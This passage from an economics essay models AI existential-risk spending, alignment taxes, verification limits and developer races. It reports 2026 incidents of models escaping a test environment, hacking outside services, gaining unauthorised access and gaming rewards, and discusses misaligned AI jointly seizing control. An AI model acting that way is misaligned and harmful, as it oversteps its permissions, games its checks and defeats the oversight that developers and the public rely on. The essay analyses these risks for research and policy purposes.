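Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random parameter values, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those with low risk and ineffective spending, it was best to spend nothing. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and cut the share of runs with no spending to 12.8%.

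### The bill for ten years

These shares are larger than Jones's own figures justify. He calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 160% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

For one person, average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $88,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. After those ten years the person has 30 years left to live instead of 40, and Jones values those 30 years at $7.5 million, or about $6.8 million after discounting. The lower risk is worth a third of a percent of that, about $23,000, which is less than the $88,000 spent.

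The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his condition for the optimum counts only one year of a sacrifice that lasts ten. Solving the condition as he wrote it reproduces his 15.8%. If the condition counts all ten years, the optimal share in the baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The risk would have to exceed about 2.4% to justify any spending, and reach 10% to justify spending 15.8% of GDP. The optimal share would also be zero in most of the random simulations.

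These shares come from the March 2025 version. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

The one-person calculation is unaffected because it divides the payment by the number of years. Smaller amounts of spending could also still be worthwhile. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) describes spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion a year, as "easy to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion. If the lives of about 340 million Americans are valued at $6.8 million each, lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $230 billion. The $1 trillion therefore pays for itself if it lowers the risk by a little over four hundredths of a percentage point,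 for example from 1% to 0.957%.

Jones's baseline function predicts only about a quarter of that reduction. But his function gives the first trillion dollars almost the same effect as the second or the tenth. When people have barely begun to work on a problem, the first money usually goes to the most promising ideas, so I find it plausible that this money would reduce risk several times more than the function predicts. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States. The case for spending therefore depends on how much risk the first dollars remove, which the model takes as given.

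### What people spend now

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. The $100 billion in Jones's slides is a thousand times as much, and 1% of US GDP is about three thousand times as much.

Ord's figure is six years old and covers all existential risks, so it is a poor measure of current spending on AI safety. But even if the world now spent $5 billion a year on AI safety, fifty times Ord's figure, that would be a twentieth of the $100 billion. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, claims that spending falls short by more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of a thousand. The post converts Jones's 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, but 8% would be about $2.4 trillion.

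The size of the gap also depends on what counts as spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate but think it is probably far too low for their purposes. The estimate leaves out the consumption people give up when regulation blocks a risky product, and many measures that reduce existential risk also have other aims. A company that delays a model for two months to test it loses mainly sales, which would not appear in a survey of safety budgets.

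### Risk that rises and then falls

In Jones's model, society faces one danger and spends money on reducing it for one period. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, new dangers arrive for as long as technology advances, and society keeps getting richer. In the original version, Aschenbrenner argued that people may be living in a "time of perils", when they have technology that could destroy them but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Researchers in that version choose between inventing consumer technology and safety technology.

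The 2024 version is simpler. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and society keeps a fraction x of it, so that consumption is C = A · x. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. Because β is larger than α, society can always become safer without becoming poorer. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. If people keep their consumption where it was, x halves, and the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it also halves.

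A planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people get. While people are poor, the planner sets x to 1, and the hazard grows along with technology. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, as in Jones's earlier model. Eventually the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

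Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on risk aversion, γ. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future stops growing while the value of extra consumption keeps shrinking. The hazard then ends up falling each year at the rate

g · (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. The total risk over all future time is finite, and civilisation has some chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard levels off or falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later.

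In the paper's simulation, technology grows at 2% a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% some 25 years from now, and then declines. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Under the formula, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve, so more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, asked why that paper's graphs covered hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk mostly think in terms of 20 to 100 years.

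The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety for the next 25 years, until the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "potentially unappealing" and trace it to the shape of their hazard function. If the first dollars spent on safety were extremely effective, the planner would start spending immediately, even while the hazard was still rising. As in Jones's model, optimal safety spending today depends on how effective the first dollars are.

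### Why faster growth can lower the total

Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the sum, over every level that society passes through, of the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Moving faster shortens the time at each level and leaves the hazard there unchanged. If a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and lasts 40 years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18%. If society crosses it in 20 years, the chance is about 10%. If society stops in the middle, the hazard continues for ever and a catastrophe is certain in the end.

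The planner's response adds to this effect. In the original version, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth raises the yearly danger for a while, but it also makes society rich enough to put safety first sooner, so society spends fewer years at risk. Under the 2024 model, people who expect faster growth also have more to lose, so they accept stricter safety measures even before they become richer.

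In the simulation, skipping a decade of danger by jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65% to just under 66%.

The argument applies when every technology speeds up together. If vaccines and the tools for engineering viruses both arrive ten years early, the world reaches the same state ten years sooner, but if only the engineering tools arrive early, the world passes through a more dangerous state that it would otherwise have avoided. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and say that favouring protective technologies could do more good than changing the speed of research as a whole. The result therefore supports speeding up AI in particular less than it supports speeding up all technology, though Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* cites it in favour of speeding up AI.

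### If policy responds badly

The falling part of the curve requires a planner who gives up more consumption as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example without such a planner, in which the hazard is A · x and x now stands for protective measures that improve only with time, so x = (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite. If it speeds up past a certain point, the measures improve too slowly to offset it, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Safety research that needs years of work would behave somewhat like x in this example.

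Actual governments and companies have weaker incentives to spend on safety than the planner. Jones points out in his slides that AI companies do not bear the full risk they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to subsidise safety. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk because whoever acts pays the cost, while the benefits go largely to future generations and other countries.

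The researcher Carl Shulman goes further in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argues that states spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest by a rival, and may do so however rich they become. On this view, the model has the wrong cause of danger, since wealth does not remove the fear. I think this is the most serious objection for AI, where companies and governments often give competition as a reason to hurry.

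It is not even certain that wealth makes people more cautious. Trammell's doubt that utility has a ceiling applies here too. He has told Epoch AI that new goods can make people less willing to give up consumption for safety as they grow richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their result. They argue that the failure would have to be severe and last a long time, because growth also leads people to demand strict regulation sooner. That reply is reasonable for a danger that builds up over a century, but if the danger is concentrated in a few years, bad policy during those years is enough to overturn the result.

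### If money cannot buy safety

The condition that β exceeds α is an assumption about the world. If it fails, people can lower the hazard only by letting their consumption fall, and in the long run they must choose between catastrophe and poverty. In Aschenbrenner's original model, it may likewise be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly runs out of useful discoveries. The 2024 simulation does not establish whether β exceeds α in reality, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the two values partly to make the graph clear.

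The timing of safety spending matters as well as the amount. In the 2024 model, a sacrifice lowers the hazard immediately. A ban on a dangerous experiment might do that, but funding work on an unsolved alignment problem does not solve it immediately. In Jones's function only the total counts, so $10 trillion spent in one year has the same effect as $1 trillion a year for ten years. If safety research depends on a chain of discoveries, a large late budget would reduce risk by less than the formula implies.

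### If the danger lies in the step

For one-off risks, which come with the introduction of a technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of progress:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

If policy doesn't change, the effect of going faster depends on ζ. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's earlier model of AI risk, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so the total hazard stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and still halves the number of years, so the total doubles. That might happen if people have less time to learn from each new system before the next one arrives.

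With a good planner, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk. At the simulation's values of β and γ, it does so if ζ is below 5 and the planner has already begun to make sacrifices for safety. The threshold is so high partly because one safety measure can protect against many new technologies. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, covers two biological experiments as easily as one. Other measures, such as safety equipment that every laboratory must buy, have to be repeated, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the saving from shared measures.

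Complete stagnation is the safest choice if all the danger comes from developing new technologies, but a poor one if existing technologies are dangerous too. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Above that rate, slowing down makes people safer. The paper's abstract does not estimate whether AI development is above or below it.

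### Safety research during a takeoff

Jones and *Existential Risk and Growth* both leave out the takeoff itself. In Jones's model, income is exogenous and safety spending doesn't affect the speed of AI. In the 2024 simulation, technology grows at a constant 2% a year for centuries. To put safety research into a simulation such as GATE, a modeller would add it to the planner's budget, let it build up a stock of safety knowledge, and make the hazard rise with effective compute and fall with that stock. The takeoff model in *Agreements Have a Clock* is built this way.

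In such a simulation, wealth might come too late to help pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same variable for how dangerous technology is and how much people can consume, so danger and wealth rise together. But GATE's planner spends a fifth of world output on AI before most of the benefits arrive, so consumption drops while effective compute climbs. Expecting to be richer later would encourage some caution, but people would be least able to afford safety while capability was rising fastest. If takeoff lasted three years, safety knowledge would also have only three years to catch up.

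## The cost of alignment and the effect of misalignment on speed

Safety work can slow AI progress because it uses chips and researchers that could otherwise make AI more capable. Misaligned AI could also do bad research for its developers, or spread faster than they intended. These effects would change the growth path without ending it, so the speed forecasts of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model may be wrong even if no catastrophe happens.

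### Three ways to write an alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that comes from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call it the "safety tax", a term they take from Paul Christiano. A modeller could add it to a takeoff model as a share of compute, as a delay, or as lower output per AI worker.

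If developers use a fraction a of effective compute C for monitoring and safety training, they have (1 − a)·C left for capability. A constant fraction causes only a short delay because effective compute grows exponentially. At half an order of magnitude a year, growth makes up for the loss of a fifth of all compute in about ten weeks, and the fraction would have to reach 68% to cause a delay of a full year. If developers use the same fraction before and during takeoff, both of Davidson's milestones arrive later by the same amount, and the time between them stays the same.

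If testing delays a system by d, developers finish it at time t but put it to work at t + d. Davidson's milestones depend on what AI could do, so keeping a finished system from customers would not directly change their dates. Keeping it out of the developers' own research would delay the milestones, because the system couldn't help build its successor during that time. A delay of a given length holds back more progress when AI is improving faster. Six months of progress multiplies effective compute by 1.8 if it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and by 10 if it grows by two orders of magnitude a year.

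In the modified task equation, L_i + θN_i, θ is the useful share of AI's work, so a θ below 1 represents lower output per worker. In research, that lower output weakens the feedback loop.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that takeoff covers four orders of magnitude and human researchers alone advance by half an order of magnitude a year. AI adds nothing during the first order of magnitude, as much progress as the humans make during the second, twice as much as they make during the third, and three times as much during the fourth. Takeoff then lasts 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 years, or about 4.2.

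| Alignment tax (illustration only) | Takeoff duration | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | none |
| A fifth of compute, starting when takeoff starts | 4.4 years | 2 months |
| A fifth of AI research is useless | 4.5 years | 4 months |
| Six months of testing before each better system joins the research | 4.7 years | 6.5 months |
| All three | 5.2 years | 12 months |
| All AI research is useless | 8 years | 46 months |

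Moderate taxes lengthen this takeoff by months, while AI whose research nobody can use nearly doubles it. The range is similar in Davidson's full model, where takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 with it. A speed forecast therefore depends most on whether AIs doing research produce useful work. Even without refusing to work, a system that has learned to cheat on tests could produce results that look good but fail months later, after other projects have come to rely on them. If fixing the damage took more time than the work had saved, θ would be negative and progress would be slower than with humans alone.

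The alignment tax can also be negative. A coding system that fakes its tests is less useful to its owner than one that does not, so correcting this behavior improves both safety and output. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe.

### If safety gets harder as AI improves

The compute-pricing model by Jensen and colleagues gives a reason why a constant share of compute may be the wrong way to represent the tax. Companies in the model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

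performance: p = B · X_p^β

safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−ω)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to each, A and B are productivity constants, and α and β measure the returns to more compute. ω (the paper writes θ) is the size of the safety tax, and when it is above zero, more capable systems are harder to make safe. The output s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A company's chance of winning the contest equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every company.

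The main result is that, if the companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only when ω is larger than α/β. This is because multiplying both amounts of compute by c changes safety by a factor of c^(α − ωβ). When α, β and ω are all 0.5, doubling all compute raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to about 10.7:1. When ω is 2 instead, doubling all compute lowers the odds to about 6.4:1, which is an 86% chance of avoiding disaster.

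The paper describes a single contest with no passage of time, but its formula can also be applied to a takeoff. If ω is 2 and α equals β, safety compute must grow with the square of performance compute to keep safety constant. A company that starts by devoting 1% of its compute to safety must use 9% once its performance compute has grown tenfold, 50% after a hundredfold increase, and 91% after a thousandfold. Total compute would then have to grow by six orders of magnitude to cross Davidson's gap of four, and his simple division would give 12 years instead of 8. If ω were 1, the original 1% would be enough throughout.

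Nobody has measured ω for the systems that would matter in a takeoff. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, which would suggest a mild trade-off. But a chatbot that gives harmless answers is much easier to check than a system that runs a research project for weeks.

The paper also considers subsidies. A very large discount on compute for one company makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can barely compete and it can put safety first. A small discount can make disaster more likely. The result for large discounts assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A company that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might spend the discount on performance instead. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many parameter values but did not prove them.

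### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce input becomes the human time needed to check it. Their formula for work that people can measure is

L_m = T_m + s_v · L_a

where T_m is human time, L_a is AI labour, and s_v is the verifiable share. A task belongs to that share if AI can do it more cheaply than a person and a person can check the result at an acceptable cost. Checking costs more when mistakes take longer to come to light. A programmer sees a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn that a decision was bad.

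The formula is the θ equation with θ equal to s_v. Some of the unverified work also does harm, which the paper represents as a leak:

X = (1 − τ) · (1 − s_v) · L_a

Here τ measures alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. The leak reduces what people can consume or invest, so it accounts for diverted resources, which GATE's budget leaves out.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI workers, people can check 30% of their work, and τ is 0.9. The leak is equivalent to 70 workers, and 300 count as productive. The other 630 do what people wanted, but the formula leaves them out because nobody checked their work. Including them would make θ equal to s_v + (1 − s_v)·τ, or 0.93 instead of 0.3. A modeller who used 0.3 for mostly aligned AI would therefore greatly exaggerate the slowdown. Using 0.3 makes more sense for high-stakes work, where people can't safely use the output of the 630 unless they can tell it from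 the output of the 70.

Catalini and colleagues write that verification strictly caps the value that AI can create, but their production function has no such cap. It combines human steering with verified work in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so more of either input always raises output, with diminishing returns. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises effective labour tenfold. A strict cap would need tasks that are complements, as in GATE, or a limit on how much each person can check. For example, if 1,000 reviewers can each supervise at most 50 AI workers, adding workers beyond 50,000 does not raise output, however cheap compute becomes.

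Anthropic ran into a limit of this sort with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze. More reviewers would not have solved everything, because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

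AI could do the checking instead, at a cost that falls as compute gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will approve the same mistakes, and that people will then trust work they should not. Developers are moving towards AI checking anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If AI checking succeeds, it will keep up with AI labour and the bottleneck will largely disappear, but if the checkers share the flaws of the systems they check, θ will look close to 1 until the mistakes come to light.

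### When slow adoption is best

Waiting can also be worthwhile because people learn about a danger before they depend on the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and each of those suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. The economy continues, so the model represents the harm as damage rather than as a chance of extinction.

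When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, a planner should switch a sector if

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the output of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if it is, η is the chance that the sector is stuck, and d is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The bracketed term is the lasting loss to a stuck sector.

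In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year, half of the sectors that adopt get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Each year without a disaster makes people less worried, so μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The old technology grows at 2% a year. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

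Faster growth delays full adoption because the potential damage grows along with the technology. With a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. The delay affects only the more dangerous sectors. Under the rule, with these numbers, the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years if growth is faster, compared with 18 if it is slower. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth always favours more adoption.

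These decades cannot be used directly in a takeoff model. The calculation requires growth to stay below the discount rate, and the 60-year result comes from a case where the gap is only 0.2 percentage points. At the 30% growth that some takeoff models produce, total welfare would be infinite and the rule would yield no result. The example also starts with two equally productive technologies, so waiting sacrifices no output at first.

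People in the model learn about the new technology as time passes, however little they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors. Early use seems likely to teach people more about AI, since developers have discovered much of what they know about its misbehaviour by running it.

Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, the damage a company bears is the square root of the damage to society, and full adoption comes roughly 12 to 18 years before it should. GATE's planner acts for the whole household but still invests heavily right away, because GATE's equations contain no damage for it to learn about.

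### Why misaligned AI could have a faster impact

Davidson distinguishes how fast AI capability improves from how fast its impact grows. If AI is aligned, he guesses that it would take about ten years to go from being used in 20% of tasks to being used in more than 95%, because people would hold deployment back. Capability would cover the same range in about three years. He is not confident in the ten-year estimate. If AI is misaligned, he thinks its impact could jump when the systems first realise that together they could disempower humanity, and try to do so, because they would then override the limits people had set.

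Misaligned AI would remove the delay d that the alignment tax imposes. This is consistent with the argument that unreliable AI researchers slow progress, because the two effects would come at different times. Development might be slow while people struggled to get useful work out of the systems, then change might be very fast once people had lost control. Misalignment that nobody noticed might not slow even the early period, since developers would skip burdensome precautions and give the systems more to do.

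A faster impact on the world does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. AI systems that seized control would still need factories, power stations and chips to expand production, and a struggle for control could destroy many of these facilities and chips.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted on 28 August, while some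 smaller experimental runs were still paused in early September. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

Anthropic disclosed in the same summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of this training by the end of August. Earlier in the year it had discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

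The companies' reports contain figures for two of the three forms of the tax.

| Form of the tax | What the companies report |
|---|---|
| Share of compute | OpenAI's monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors |
| Delay | Two weeks for some of OpenAI's training and longer for its largest run; several weeks for some of Anthropic's |
| Lower output per AI worker | No figure |

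Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If monitoring added the 20% to all of OpenAI's compute, it would take up a sixth of the new total. Compute growth of half an order of magnitude a year would make up for that in about eight weeks. The real overhead could be smaller because the monitoring covers only some work, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

The length of a pause is a poor measure of lost progress. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped all work, and that Anthropic's training pause was plausibly much more expensive than its pause in security tests. If OpenAI had stopped all work for two weeks while effective compute was growing twelvefold a year, it would have missed about 10% growth. Smaller training runs continued, which reduces the loss, but the largest run was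 paused for longer, which increases it. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

Much of this work went into isolating computers and monitoring models, which contains a misaligned system without aligning it, so the resources used don't show what it would take to build an aligned one. Some of the work, such as rebuilding a network, is done once, while monitoring uses compute every day. The pauses may have saved time if a worse incident would otherwise have forced a longer one. When one company pauses, its rivals can continue, so the field's frontier may slow less than the company does.

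The evidence also covers only misalignment that people noticed and could respond to. This misalignment slowed development, as we would expect from the argument about unreliable AI. The models got past limits on individual computer systems but did not remove human control over deployment in general, so these events don't test Davidson's prediction.

Companies may not respond the same way next time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause, and competition makes such commitments hard to keep. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. In a takeoff model, d would then depend on how capable the next system is and how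 much safety researchers have learned. A constant six months would be too long for a system that is easy to make safe and too short for one nobody yet knows how to align.

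## Races in which haste raises the chance of disaster

GATE's planner has no competitors, so it never has to choose between being careful and being first. In race models, developers do face this choice. Each developer decides how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions slow them down, and these decisions determine the probability of disaster. Economists had earlier built race models for patents, in which the loser misses a reward but the race itself endangers nobody.

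### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many later papers build on it, including the one by Jensen and colleagues that models compute pricing.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's win. At e = 0 the teams don't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

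Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows every capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays behind if

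s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it already gets 0.2 from the leader's win (half of 0.4). If the leader tried a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team would prefer to undercut it at just under 0.3, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.4 to about 0.15. In equilibrium the second team builds nothing, yet its willingness to cut corners costs the leader more than half of its precautions.

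Teams may also know less than this. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose s = μ/(en). In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues considered that close to reality, since developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases the maximum is again 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

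| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A high μ, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, always lowers the risk. As μ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions. Less enmity also lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 6, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and about 2% with two, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness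 gains little.

### Why more information can make things worse

In the first row of the table, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, because a small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning by no more than it raises the danger. When capabilities are public, the lead is under 0.5 in three races out of four, and in those races the leader takes less than full precautions. The fourth race can't offset the added danger, because a leader who is far ahead can't take more than full precautions.

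Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the parameter values. Public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the last row because, when all teams know each other's capabilities, a high risk requires only that the top two be close, which can happen even when both are strong. When each team knows only its own capability, a high risk requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ rises.

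In the preceding model, the slightest advantage wins outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states competing for a dangerous military technology and let the importance of small leads vary. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, the race is less risky when information about capability is public than when it is private, except where a small lead nearly decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

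### Developers that fall behind

In the precipice model, the trailing team only threatens to be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would actually use a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the trailing state is capable, it may use the technology even while it is behind.

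A leader may be able to persuade its rival to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. If technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

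The Anh Han and his co-authors study races with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well instead of calculating the best one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has people play such a race. Two players each choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. A player who chooses Safe loses 1 point and moves forward 1 step, while a player who chooses Unsafe loses no points and moves 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. In nine rounds, a player who always chooses Unsafe moves 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one who always chooses Safe. The prize for the race is 100 points. According to the title, falling behind drives players to choose Unsafe.

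*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the danger in a two-player game by Domingos and Han of the same length. Each Unsafe choice raises a company's own risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize, but doesn't harm its rival. This models a ruinous product failure better than human extinction, because a company's caution protects it less if its rival's recklessness can also destroy it. The paper also reports that language models played the game with more extreme policies than people did, so they would be a poor substitute for human players in such experiments.

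### Safety research that leads to more haste

Suppose researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and every developer learns the method. In GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from December 2022, Robert Trager and colleagues ask whether such breakthroughs always make AI safer. Developers might respond to the lower risk by dropping precautions of their own, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Technical safety research alone may not be enough, according to the tool's announcement, *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance*.

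The precipice model has no safety research in it, but a small extension shows how strong this effect could be. Let a discovery remove a share q of the danger for free, so that the winner succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)s. Repeating the derivation for public capabilities, the leader's chance of success becomes (1 − q)Δ/e, as long as the second team has precautions left to cut. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, these are the results:

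| Share of the danger removed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A tenth | 64% |
| A sixth | 67% |
| A quarter | 60% |
| Half | 40% |

A modest discovery that makes corner-cutting less dangerous for the second team makes disaster more likely, because the second team then cuts more precautions and the leader has to cut more of its own to stay ahead. At a sixth, the second team has no precautions left to cut, and further discoveries lower the risk.

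Research that reduces how much capability developers must give up for safety works much better. If a unit of safety requires giving up only half a unit of capability, a leader with the same lead can double its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The amount of offsetting therefore depends on whether a discovery mostly speeds up careful developers or mostly protects careless ones.

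### Second prizes and second moves

The precipice model assumes that a lead of any size produces a single winner and that players move only once. Several models from 2025 and 2026 relax one or both assumptions.

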